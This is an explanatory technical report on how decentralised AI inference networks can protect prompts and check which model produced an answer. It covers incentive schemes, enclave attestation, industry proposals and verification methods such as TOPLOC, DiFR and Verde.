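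If a watcher is rewarded only for catching cheats, and nobody cheats, every check loses money. Watchers who want to save money then stop checking, which makes cheating profitable. *It Takes Two* (2024) traces the name for this problem, the *verifier's dilemma*, to a 2015 paper by Luu and others. The problem gets worse as a network becomes more honest, because there are fewer cheats to catch.

*opML* (2024), which proposes an optimistic system for machine learning, calculates how much cheating goes unpunished. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *R* the reward for catching a cheat and *L* what the watcher loses if a false answer stands. A server that cheats at random in less than *c*/(*R* + *L*) of its jobs will never be caught, because watchers motivated by money won't check its work.

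Zhang and Wang assume that catching a cheat earns the watcher 100 times the cost of a check, after expenses. Servers then cheat on about one job in 101, watchers check about one in 151, and 0.98% of all answers are false and undetected. Someone who makes 50 requests a day would receive a false answer about every two days.

The watchers in this example check 0.66% of jobs. Proof of Sampling would require the same rate without collusion, and allowing for collusion raises it to 0.735%. So nearly all of the improvement comes from not letting anyone decide whether a check is worthwhile. The protocol picks jobs at random and pays the checker whether or not it finds anything wrong.

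The comparison does favour Hyperbolic's own method. If the reward for catching a cheat were 1,000 times the cost of a check, the undetected share would fall to about 0.1%, though even a larger reward would not bring it to zero.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that the difficulty is general. The paper is about checking how a model was trained, but the theorem covers any system in which checkers report only "Success" or "Fail". No such system can have a stable outcome in which the worker is always honest and the checkers always check. However much the network pays for catching a cheat, if cheating is rare enough, the expected reward is less than the cost of checking, and a checker does better to report "Success" every time without checking.

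One solution is to ask checkers for more than a verdict. In Proof of Sampling, B has to produce the whole answer without seeing A's. If B makes up an answer, its hash won't match the hash of A's answer, and B could lose its stake.

*VeriLLM* (2025) has a similar rule for groups of checkers. When the group accepts an answer, the worker and the checkers who agree with it each receive 6 units, and every checker who disagrees loses 2. When the group rejects an answer and the worker doesn't object, the worker loses 2 as well.

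An honest worker can pay for a second vote by a larger group, and gets back twice the cost if it wins. The designers intend this to be worthwhile for honest workers but not for cheats. The second vote is needed because the first is not very reliable. With an odd number of checkers, each likely enough to be honest, an honest answer is guaranteed only a better than even chance of passing. How likely each checker must be to be honest depends on how often honest machines disagree by accident. If they disagree 5% of the time, the probability must be above about 55%.

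*It Takes Two* proposes *peer prediction*, which pays a checker according to how its report compares with another checker's report on the same job. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. A network could also plant some false answers to quickly catch checkers that approve everything. This takes extra computing, and it works only if checkers can't tell the planted answers from real ones.

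All of these rules weaken if one person secretly controls the checkers. A group that agrees on a false answer in advance can collect the reward for agreeing.

### An investor's account of a failure

In early 2024, 0xJeff made his first investment in an AI project, a decentralised inference network that later failed. In *Most Decentralized Inference Players will FAIL due to a TRUST Problem* (August 2026), he gives three reasons for the failure, and he thinks most of it comes down to "trust & verification". The first reason is "Flawed Tokenomics & Incentives", meaning how the network issued its own crypto token and whom it rewarded with it.

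The investor now sees six or seven similar projects on Bittensor, a crypto network with its own token, TAO, and expects most of them to become "an inference farm". In crypto, farming usually means collecting token rewards for activity that no real customer wanted. Delphi Digital similarly complains that operators can game a network to look as if they are serving the model the customer paid for, especially if they earn tokens for it.

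Spot checks don't stop operators from farming token rewards. An operator can send requests to its own machine, answer them all correctly with the right model, and pass every check. It makes a profit if the token rewards are worth more than the fees and the electricity. The network will have a lot of reported traffic and may look healthy until the token's price falls and the operators leave.

A stake held in the network's own token also becomes a weaker deterrent when the token's price falls. After the Fable 5 order, TAO rose to almost $283 and then fell back to about $236 by 18 June. A stake worth $99,000 at the peak would have been worth about $82,600 a few days later, too little to deter the $1,000 lie. Stakes in dollars, or in a token tied to the dollar, would avoid this problem.

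One investor's memory of one project is weak evidence, and he was promoting a paid newsletter. But investors in this field have reasons to be optimistic, so their doubts deserve some weight. Jesus Rodriguez, who founded a crypto data firm and has built and sold AI companies, told The Defiant that decentralised AI "has never found product market fit". He thinks the products have mostly been worse than the centralised ones, though he doesn't object to the idea itself.

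### What a stake cannot deter

A spot check compares answers, so it can only catch an operator who returns a wrong one. If the owner of a worker's PC runs the right model, returns a perfect summary and keeps a copy of the employment contract, the second run will match the first. For this kind of cheating *p* is zero, so no stake is large enough to deter it.

Checking adds to the danger because server B sees the contract too. If the two servers' answers differ, the rules of Proof of Sampling also require both to publish the request to the whole network so that the other nodes can vote. An honest user whose server cheated then gets back the fee plus a third of the stake, which is 50 cents in the example of a job that costs one cent to run, but by then every operator in the network may have read the contract.

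A user could put a unique fake password in the prompt, and any attempt to use it would show that somebody had read the prompt. But to confiscate a stake, the network would have to prove which machine the password leaked from, and a careful thief would copy the contract without trying the password. Polosukhin proposes running the model on hardware that hides the prompt from the machine's owner.

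## The case for hardware that proves what it is running

Polosukhin's proposal relies on *protected hardware*, a feature of some processors that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including any software the owner controls. The processor also signs a certificate that identifies the program. If the isolation and the certificate both work, the user can send the employment contract to a stranger's machine without trusting the stranger.

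### Why the protection has to be in the chip

Encryption protects stored data and data sent over the internet, but a chip running a model normally has to work on unencrypted data. Cryptographers have found ways to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper from the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, considers these methods too immature for AI inference.

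Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, but the machine that makes the proof still has to read the prompt. They are also slow. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024) cites the leading system at the time, which took 15 minutes to prove one token from a model with 13 billion weights, so a 100-token answer would have taken at least 25 hours.

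So the contract has to be readable somewhere, and engineers try to make that place, called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE) or *enclave*, small and hard to get into. The processor stops every other program, even the operating system, from accessing the enclave's memory. It also disables the debugging tools that would let an owner pause the program and look inside. Software alone couldn't do this, because whoever controls the operating system could switch off the protection.

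Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written programs, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* by MIRI, an AI safety research institute. Newer processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs ordinary software.

The GPU is a separate chip, so the contract also needs protection on its way there. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have a protected mode. The enclave on the main processor decrypts the contract and re-encrypts it for the GPU, which decrypts it in its own private memory. The provider can reserve a GPU without this mode for the enclave, but the contract then travels between the chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight". Their paper does not cover the connections between several GPUs, though the largest models need many GPUs.

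Lee and colleagues expect protected hardware to slow a model down very little, because the chips do the same arithmetic and the only extra work is encrypting what they store or send. They base this on how the chips work, not on a benchmark. The actual slowdown will depend on the model and on how much data moves between chips, so a customer would need to time the same model with the protection on and off to measure it.

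### From published code to an encrypted prompt

An enclave is of little use if the user can't tell what is running in it. A dishonest operator could load a program that saves every prompt, and the processor would protect that program just as well. *Attestation* deals with this. Miller, who has audited several of these services as a volunteer, describes a sequence that would go roughly like this for the employment contract:

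1. The provider publishes the source code that will run in the enclave. Anyone can check whether it stores prompts or sends them elsewhere.
2. The provider *builds* the code, which means converting it into the files that the machine will run, and publishes their fingerprint. Changing a single instruction would change the fingerprint.
3. The operator starts the machine. The hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads. The program in the enclave then creates two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and that key never leaves the enclave.
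4. The processor signs a certificate that contains the fingerprints and the public key. The GPU signs a certificate about its own state.
5. The user's software, or *client*, fetches the certificates. It checks that the signatures come from genuine chips and compares the fingerprints with the published ones.
6. If they match, the client encrypts the contract with the public key and sends it. If they don't, it sends nothing.

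The operator then passes along data that it can't read. The program in the enclave decrypts the contract, runs the model and encrypts the summary before sending it back.

The certificate has to include the public key. Otherwise, an operator could show the user a genuine certificate from a protected machine, supply a key of its own, and read whatever the user sent. The client also has to check that the certificate is current. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a client that sends a new random number with each request for a certificate, so an operator cannot reuse an old certificate. The client makes the comparison on the customer's own computer, so, according to the company, the customer does not have to take Phala's word for the result.

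A provider can also use protected hardware without giving customers any privacy from the provider itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a set-up in which the provider decrypts each prompt on an ordinary server and forwards it to the enclave. The enclave may still protect the model's weights from thieves, but the provider can read the prompts. Customers therefore need to ask where prompts are decrypted, as well as whether the service has an enclave.

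Attestation has two other limits. First, it describes the software at start-up, and a virtual machine can change a great deal afterwards. Lee and colleagues suggest running each user's session in a fresh *container* (a sealed-off package of software) and restarting the whole virtual machine regularly. Second, a matching fingerprint may not identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose program that can load many different models, so the weights need their own fingerprint.

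### Why old certificates are worth keeping

Suppose the user sends the contract on Monday, and on Friday a researcher discovers that one version of the provider's software leaks prompts. The user wants to know which version was running on Monday. The machine may have restarted since then, and its current certificate covers only its current software.

A public log of certificates and code changes can show whether the faulty version was running on Monday. If Monday's certificate has that version's fingerprint, the user knows that the contract was at risk, though not whether anyone took it. If the fingerprint is different, the provider has evidence that it was running another version.

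The log also helps the many users who never look at a certificate, because a volunteer can examine old ones on their behalf. An operator who ran a spying version for even an hour would leave signed evidence. This works only if the log is complete, which clients can enforce by refusing any certificate that isn't in it. The log should also be stored where the provider can't quietly edit it, which is a reasonable use for a blockchain (a shared public record that is very hard to alter).

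A provider can publish a log of certificates because, unlike stored prompts, it contains no customer text. Miller describes attestation as a way for Phala and others to give evidence that they have kept their promise of *zero data retention*, meaning they don't store prompts and answers after processing them.

### Who must still be trusted

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that enclaves "just shift who needs to be trusted". The user with the contract still depends on at least five things.

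Users have to trust the chip maker. A flaw in the chip's isolation could let the machine's owner read the contract. The maker must also guard the keys that sign its certificates, because a thief with one of them could certify an unprotected machine.

An enclave protects a program from outsiders but can't fix flaws in it, so publishing the code helps only if competent people read it. In November, an attacker exploited flaws in the software inside NEAR AI's enclave to run malicious code there.

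An intruder on the computer that builds the program can add code that isn't in the published source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer to defend against this with a *reproducible* build, in which anyone who repeats the process gets an identical file. Other people can then build the program themselves and compare fingerprints. But they may all be using the same third-party tools and libraries, and a malicious change to one of those would be in every copy.

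A client app that skips the comparison, or always reports a match, makes the certificate worthless. If the provider wrote the app and nobody else has checked it, the user must still trust the provider. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, says that no off-the-shelf code existed for protecting the whole route from a laptop to a protected GPU, so the group wrote its own. Google Cloud now supplies a kit for developers. A third party can also examine the certificate. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that uses Intel Trust Authority for this and calls it independent. It is independent of Cohere, but if the processor is also Intel's, Intel decides whether its own chip's certificate is valid.

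*The building.* Someone who has the machine in front of them can try attacks that a remote intruder can't.

Someone also has to decide which fingerprints clients should accept, since every software update produces a new one. If the provider can add fingerprints whenever it likes, it can approve a version that saves prompts. If customers must approve each update, an urgent security fix may have to wait for them. Old versions are a danger too, because an operator could start one with a known flaw and get a genuine certificate for it. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, counts software updates among their challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

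This is a long list, but users of an ordinary cloud service rely on most of it already.

| What could expose the contract | Ordinary cloud service | Service on protected hardware |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator who reads the machine's memory | Yes | No, if the isolation works |
| Code that stores prompts | Yes, and customers usually can't see the code | Yes, but outsiders can look for it if the code is public |
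| A tampered build | Yes | Yes, unless others repeat the build and compare |
| A flaw in the chip's isolation | Yes, if an attacker can run programs on the same machine | Yes |
| A stolen signing key | No, because customers don't rely on certificates | Yes |
| A dishonest or faulty app | Yes | Yes, and it may also skip the comparison |
| Someone with physical access | Yes | Yes, but encrypted memory makes it harder |

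If the same company offers both services at a similar price, the protected one is the better choice for privacy. Its customers no longer have to trust every administrator, and they can hold the company to a policy that it might otherwise change. For example, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for business customers who want to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic told its customers about the rule, but customers could not tell from outside if a provider secretly started saving prompts. Adding retention code inside an enclave would change the fingerprint, and a careful client would then stop sending prompts.

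A well-known cloud company that doesn't use enclaves is harder to compare with a stranger who does. The stranger's certificate removes many risks that the cloud company's customers accept, but physical attacks become a much bigger worry. The cloud company has guards and locked doors to keep attackers away from the machine, while in an open network the person the user wants to keep out has physical access to it.

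Enclaves do little to meet the user's other needs. The machine's owner can still shut it down, and a signature from Intel doesn't give a customer who has been harmed anyone to sue.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

*Confidential Inference Systems* assumes a strong attacker, who may fully control every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave, including the computer it runs on. The user, the model's owner and the owner of the machines each treat the other two as possible attackers. The paper takes its goal from an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, which wants to ensure that reading the protected data is no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". As with a stake, the defence works as long as cheating costs more than it gains, so an enclave that adequately protects one employment contract may not be enough for a bank's trading plans,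 which are worth more to an attacker.

The design Anthropic was working on placed more trust in the owner of the machines. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post about the same paper, explains that AI chips did not yet have well-established ways to share encrypted memory with the main processor. In the meantime, Anthropic would rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the *hypervisor*, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines. That may be fine when the provider is a large cloud company that could lose a contract, but it wouldn't help users of an open network, who are trying to avoid trusting the owner.

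In Anthropic's design, a small program called a *loader* decrypts data for the AI chip. It accepts only software signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs software only after several engineers have reviewed it. A *keyserver* checks the loader's certificate and releases the decryption keys if the certificate passes. Most of the remaining software can then change often without putting the data at risk.

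Users would still have to trust Anthropic in two places. Whoever runs the keyserver decides which software counts as trustworthy, although Anthropic was considering letting other parties run independent keyservers. A separate server decrypts each prompt to turn it into tokens, and the post does not cover that server's security. Anthropic called this early research, meant to protect users' data and prevent the theft of Claude's weights.

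*OpenPcc (2026)*, which proposes an open design, criticises Anthropic's paper for giving only a high-level overview, with nothing anyone could deploy. It also criticises Google for publishing neither the source code nor the program files for Private AI Compute. Outsiders would struggle to learn much from a certificate for such a system, because a matching fingerprint shows only that the machine is running the same secret code as before.

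*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a conflict between privacy and safety monitoring. Some misuse shows up only across many requests, but a provider with zero data retention has no old requests to compare. OpenAI's answer, *Private Safety Processing*, leaves the text on the customer's own systems or encrypts it with keys that the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns and reports only the category and severity of any problem to OpenAI. According to the post, this keeps the text from OpenAI's personnel, but there is an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI must legally report. OpenAI has also published a white paper on the system.

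On 25 November, OpenAI began testing a companion feature, *Private Inference*, with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the feature runs models in attested enclaves and that OpenAI has given no date for a general release. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), describes the industry as moving from promising not to look at customers' data to building systems that prevent it from looking. That is a fair description of the aim, but whether customers get more than a promise will depend on how much of the code OpenAI opens to inspection by them or by auditors they trust.

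### Smaller services already selling it

Three smaller services, NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, already use protected hardware as a selling point. Miller reports that NEAR AI and Phala both build on software called dstack, and that Venice's encrypted service therefore depends on it too. A serious flaw in dstack could affect customers of all three. Chutes, which lets anyone plug in a GPU, also has a protected mode. Chutes' *Private AI Inference* says this mode combines Intel's protected virtual machines with NVIDIA's protected GPUs.

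Miller estimates that providers of this kind handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens. Buying from one of them doesn't guarantee protection. When an intruder accessed prompts at Phala this autumn, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the safeguards.

Customers also need to know how much of the work happens inside the enclave. OpenGradient's *Private Inference* offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through enclaves on a decentralised network. The best models from these companies are closed, so the enclave presumably has to forward the prompt to the company that runs the model. This could hide the user's identity from that company, but the company would still see the prompt, including any contract in it.

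### Enclaves on strangers' machines

Lee and colleagues wrote their paper for Atoma, an open network that pays operators extra for offering protected hardware. When a user asks for privacy, a program on a blockchain assigns the request to one of these operators' enclaves. Atoma's design has two ways of checking the certificate.

In *user attestation*, the user connects directly to the enclave and checks its certificate at the start of each session. Web browsers can't do this, so the user has to install a small local app. A dishonest user could wait until the node had started work, then claim the certificate was invalid and refuse to pay, so Atoma requires users to report the result of the check before computation begins.

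In *on-chain attestation*, a verification service checks each enclave when it joins, and the network records the enclave's public key on the blockchain. Users look up the key and encrypt their prompts with it. They need no special software, and anyone can inspect the record and see whether the network has revoked a key.

On-chain attestation is more convenient, but the user has to rely on the verifier. In 2024 the service that Lee and colleagues had in mind couldn't check certificates from Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines. One of their alternatives was a committee of nodes that would vote on whether a certificate was valid. The user would then have to trust most of the committee, much as in the voting schemes that enclaves might have replaced.

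The on-chain version also puts the encrypted prompt on the blockchain, unless it is too large, and anyone can copy it from there. If the enclave's private key leaks or someone breaks the encryption, even years later, every copy becomes readable. With user attestation, the prompt goes straight to the enclave, so far fewer people can store it, and that privacy seems a good enough reason to install the app.

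Atoma divides the power to decide which software is acceptable. Hardware makers approve their own components, Atoma approves its own software, and the community can reject a version found to be flawed. In one version of the plan, nodes would treat the latest release on Atoma's GitHub page (a site where developers publish code) as the approved one. Even if the nodes had thousands of independent owners, whoever controlled that page could change what ran on all of them, at least until the community noticed.

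Lee and colleagues think attacks on the enclaves are unlikely because they are expensive and the network assigns requests at random, so an attacker couldn't target a particular person's contract. But some randomly assigned prompts contain secrets, as Together's stolen samples did, and an operator with many nodes would see a steady supply of them. Random assignment therefore protects users better against someone targeting them specifically than against a thief who will take any working password.

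The hardware requirement also limits who can join. Lee and colleagues list recent Intel and AMD server processors and NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from the Hopper generation onwards, none of which are in an ordinary gaming PC. A network that requires enclaves therefore excludes most of the idle home computers that Lin and Zhang hope to use, leaving people who own or rent server equipment.

In return, the network might be able to offer closed models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a developer could send encrypted weights to other people's machines, where only the enclave could decrypt them. In principle, a model like Fable 5 could run on hundreds of independently owned servers without any owner being able to copy it. But the enclaves would need a decryption key, and the developer would probably run the keyserver. A government could order the developer to stop issuing keys, and any enclave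 that started up after that would be unable to load the model.

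## Can anyone check that the right model produced the answer?

A gaming PC has no protected hardware to certify what it is running, so a network of home computers needs another way to show which model wrote the summary of the employment contract. Proof of Sampling has a second machine answer the same request, but two honest machines can give different answers.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers keep only a limited number of digits for each number in a model and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Neither answer is exactly right, but someone running the model honestly could get either one.

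A GPU splits long sums into parts so that it can work on them at the same time. Different GPUs split them differently, and even a single GPU doesn't always split them the same way. A server usually processes several users' requests together, in a *batch*, and its software chooses a split that is fast for a batch of that size. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this variation with batch size is the main reason a service gives different answers to identical requests. The wording of the contract summary can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

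The software also adds randomness deliberately, by drawing each token at random according to the probabilities the model gives every possible token. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. The draws come from a formula that starts with a number called the *seed*, so two machines with the same formula and seed can make the same draws, though they will still round differently.

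Rounding errors are tiny, so they rarely change the next token. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, an error can change which one is chosen, and from then on the model is continuing a different text. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

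*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often this happens in two small Llama models. Changing the batch size altered 0.32% to 0.59% of tokens, counting only up to the first difference in each answer. If those rates stay constant throughout a 200-token summary, an honest run will match a reference run completely only 31% to 53% of the time.

Rounding differences are a serious problem for Proof of Sampling, because it compares hashes, which show only whether two texts are identical. Unless the network first removes these differences, honest servers will keep flagging each other as dishonest.

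These differences can be removed on identical machines. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that depend on batch size so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out the same. The change made the software slower. In a separate test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two reproducible versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on this work.

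Members of an open network run models on different graphics cards (GPUs). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of GPUs can change a model's answers. The effect is especially large in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because an early difference can change the rest of the chain. Most checks for open networks therefore accept small differences and look for ones too large for rounding to explain.

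### Checking a finished answer in one pass

Generating an answer is slow because the model can't start on token 101 until it has chosen token 100. Checking is faster because the checker already has the finished answer. It can feed the prompt and answer, such as a contract and its summary, into the model together and compute the numbers for every position in a single pass, which engineers call *prefill*.

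*VeriLLM*, by researchers at a company called Gradient Network and several universities, builds a whole network around this shortcut. The network splits the model into slices, and a group of machines holds identical copies of each slice. The contract summary would go through it like this:

1. A central scheduler picks one machine in each group to serve the request and several to check it. The picks depend on a random number that comes with a proof, so anyone can confirm that the scheduler didn't choose its favourites.
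2. The serving machines write the summary token by token. Each signs a fingerprint of its intermediate values, and the scheduler stores the values.
3. When the summary is finished, the scheduler sends each checker the stored inputs for its slice. The checker runs them all in one pass.
4. The checker publishes a fingerprint of its own results. Only then does it receive the serving machine's results, compare the two sets and submit a sealed verdict.
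5. The scheduler draws some random positions, and each checker has to reveal the numbers it computed there. A program on a blockchain compares them with everyone else's. A checker that skipped the work has no good numbers to reveal and loses part of its stake.

Checkers in the last group also confirm that the intermediate values lead to the words in the summary. Otherwise, an operator could write the summary with a small, cheap model and then run it through the large one once to produce convincing values.

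The scheduler sends serving and checking jobs in the same format, so when a machine receives a long text, its operator can't tell at first which kind of job it is. This discourages checkers from skipping work, because they might be serving a real user. It does less to stop a dishonest server, because only a serving machine goes on to receive tokens one at a time. Its operator could do the first pass honestly and then switch to something that takes less compute, and the network would depend on the checkers to detect the switch.

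### What a check costs and how often it is wrong

*VeriLLM* puts the computing time for a check at about 1% of that for the original inference. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give a much higher figure for the same shortcut. They report that a single pass often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation does, so a check would take 20% to 33% as much computing time as generating the answer.

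These figures probably describe different situations. A machine that generates one answer at a time leaves most of its computing power idle, so checking the finished text in one pass takes a tiny fraction of the time it took to generate. A busy server generates many answers at once and leaves much less of its power idle, so checking in one pass saves less. The 1% is also for a single checker, and VeriLLM uses several.

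Recording jobs on a blockchain also costs money. *VeriLLM* reports fees of $0.0032 per job on Optimism, a low-cost blockchain, which is 57 times what a BeeNet worker earns for a 1,000-token answer. A network with prices like BeeNet's would have to record many jobs together, which *VeriLLM* leaves for future work, or check only a small share of them.

The researchers tested the method with one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ten machines, including NVIDIA cards and Apple computers. A computer stores each number as some digits multiplied by a power of two, and the check first compares the powers. When an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 both ran the full model, about 3% of the powers differed in one set of 3,584 values, which is within the protocol's 5% limit. When the NVIDIA card ran a compressed version instead, about 17% differed.

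With its chosen limits, the check caught 99.85% of the cheating in the tests and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest work. That false alarm rate is more worrying when cheating is rare. If 100 jobs out of 10,000 were dishonest, the check would catch nearly all of them but also flag 188 of the 9,900 honest ones, so almost two-thirds of the flagged jobs would be honest.

These mistakes cost honest operators money if the penalty is losing their stake. With the stake and checking rate in the Proof of Sampling example, a false-alarm rate of 1.9% would take about a tenth of an honest server's profit. A vote among several checkers would reduce the damage if their mistakes were independent. It would help much less if the accused machine had an unusual chip, because every checker would see the same unexpected numbers.

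### One honest checker or an honest majority

The first version of *VeriLLM* claimed to be secure as long as one checker per job was honest. An honest checker outvoted by any number of dishonest ones could publish a *zero-knowledge proof* that the serving machine's result was wrong. This is a mathematical proof about a calculation that other people can check without seeing the private data in it.

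According to the same paper, making such a proof is orders of magnitude more expensive than inference and economically infeasible for busy services. Proofs might still be used in rare disputes, but somebody would have to be willing and able to make one.

Version 4 settles disputes with a second vote by a larger committee. One honest checker can't win a vote alone, so the network now needs an honest majority among all its nodes. The limitations section still gives the old assumption of one honest checker per task, which the new rules don't support.

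The second committee may have to be very large. Let *r* be the share of honest nodes, *μ* the probability that an honest node's result is off by accident, and *ξ* the risk of a wrong verdict that the network will accept. The number of members must be greater than

ln(1/*ξ*) / [2(*r*(1 − *μ*) − ½)²].

With *μ* at 5% and *ξ* at 0.1%, a committee of 52 is enough if 80% of the nodes are honest, but it takes 705 if only 60% are. Even if each checker cost only 1% as much as the answer, 705 of them would cost about seven times as much. Whether a network can count on an honest majority depends on how many separate people control its nodes.

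### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A simpler arrangement is for the server to attach evidence to its answer that anyone with a copy of the model can check later. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses values from the model's last layer as this evidence. Storing all of them would take 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, so the server keeps only the 128 largest values from each set of 32 tokens.

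The largest values are the most reliable. A small value can be what remains when two large numbers nearly cancel out, and that remainder can be mostly rounding error. Ong and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts and then recomputed the values for the 2,048th token. The powers of two matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

The server has to record each value and its position, which would normally take six bytes per value. TOPLOC saves space by treating each position and value as a point on a graph and finding a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The polynomial's 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and decoding needs two more bytes, so the fingerprint is 258 bytes. The fingerprints for the contract and a 200-token summary would total about 2 kilobytes.

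To check the answer, someone runs the contract and the summary through the model in one pass and compares the largest values with the fingerprints. Ong and colleagues tested this with three small models and various GPUs. They report that it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and never flagged an unaltered run.

Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's fixed limits fail to catch subtler changes, such as rounding the weights. The problem seems to be the limits rather than the fingerprints, because software the team trained to classify the same fingerprints could recognise a model with 4-bit weights after only a few tokens.

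They also point out a weakness that better limits won't fix. A fingerprint shows that the large model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. The operator can write the summary with the small, cheap model, then run it through the large model once to produce a perfect fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves the operator nothing, since making the fingerprint takes as much computing and memory as running the right model. This is true of memory but seems too strong for computing. They estimate that a single pass runs three to five times as fast as generation, so an operator with a small model that needs very little computing could still use less in total.

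### Replaying the random choices

Their main method, Token-DiFR, deals with this by checking how the server chose each word. The user or the network gives the server a seed in advance, and the checker later uses it to replay the same random draws.

At each step, the model gives every token *i* a score, ℓᵢ. In the version they study, which many serving programs use, the software adds a random number *g*ᵢ multiplied by the temperature *T*:

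*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ.

It then picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes every *g*ᵢ, so the checker can compute its own totals and find the token with the highest one. The evidence against the server is the gap between that highest total and the checker's total for the token the server returned.

For example, the checker's totals might be 10.02 for "employee" and 10.01 for "worker". If the server wrote "employee", the tokens match and the gap is zero. If it wrote "worker", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it wrote a word with a total of 6.50, the gap is 3.52, which is much more suspicious. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with averages from trusted machines.

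In the tests, over 98% of the server's tokens exactly matched the checker's, so a server has little freedom to write different ones. An operator who wrote the summary with a small model would produce many large gaps, whatever the large model's internal values were.

The checker needs more tokens to detect smaller changes. With Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models tested, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the full version almost perfectly. If the server rounded only its stored record of the earlier text to 8 bits, the checker needed thousands of tokens. When the comparison included honest machines with different GPUs, averaging the gaps didn't reliably reveal a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even over 10,000 tokens. It worked when the checker and the server used the same equipment.

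A single 200-token summary would therefore often be too short to show that an operator had used 4-bit weights, but a few together would usually be enough.

Catching a single altered word is harder. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the checker's copy of the model excluded about one in 2,500 output tokens as too unlikely. At that rate, roughly 8% of honest 200-token summaries would contain such a token, so one strange word doesn't prove that somebody tampered with the contract summary. Looking at how unlikely the word was could help, but the checker would still have to trade off false alarms against missed tampering.

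For short answers, Karvonen and colleagues propose Activation-DiFR, another fingerprint of the model's internal values. The server and checker use the same random matrix to compress thousands of values into a handful, then measure the distance between their results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights, and the fingerprints used 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR doesn't show which model wrote the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

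Both methods need a checker that has the model's weights. Token-DiFR also needs the server to accept a seed and disclose exactly how it picks tokens. Some services generate text faster by having a small model propose tokens and a large one accept or reject them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to check this setup, but it requires the server to keep extra records, and they haven't tested it.

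### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*Verde* (2025) removes the rounding differences instead of tolerating them. Its RepOps library makes common model operations give bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. Two honest servers should then always agree, so any disagreement means at least one server is wrong.

When two servers give different answers, a referee can find out which one is wrong without repeating the whole job. The usual approach is a binary search, in which the servers first compare fingerprints of their work at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement started in the second half, and if they don't, it started in the first. The servers then split that half in two and compare again. In a calculation with a million steps, about 20 rounds are enough to find the first step on which they disagree, and the referee only has to compute that step.

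The main expense is the second server, which at least doubles the cost because it has to run the entire job. The reproducible operations add more, though *Verde* puts the total at less than ten times the cost of running the program once. The library covers the Llama models and an older model, DistilBERT. Someone would have to extend it to support any model that needs other operations.

*VeriLLM* places Verde among the methods that implicitly assume an honest majority. That seems a little unfair, because Verde adapts *refereed delegation*, an older technique that normally needs only one honest server and an honest referee. Verde does need an honest majority if a committee of nodes acts as the referee. If the same cheat controls both servers, they will agree with each other and no dispute will reach the referee.

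### Proofs that need no second run

A zero-knowledge proof lets the user check that the right model produced an answer without trusting a committee or a second server. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches to the answer a proof that those weights produced it from the user's prompt. The user still has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

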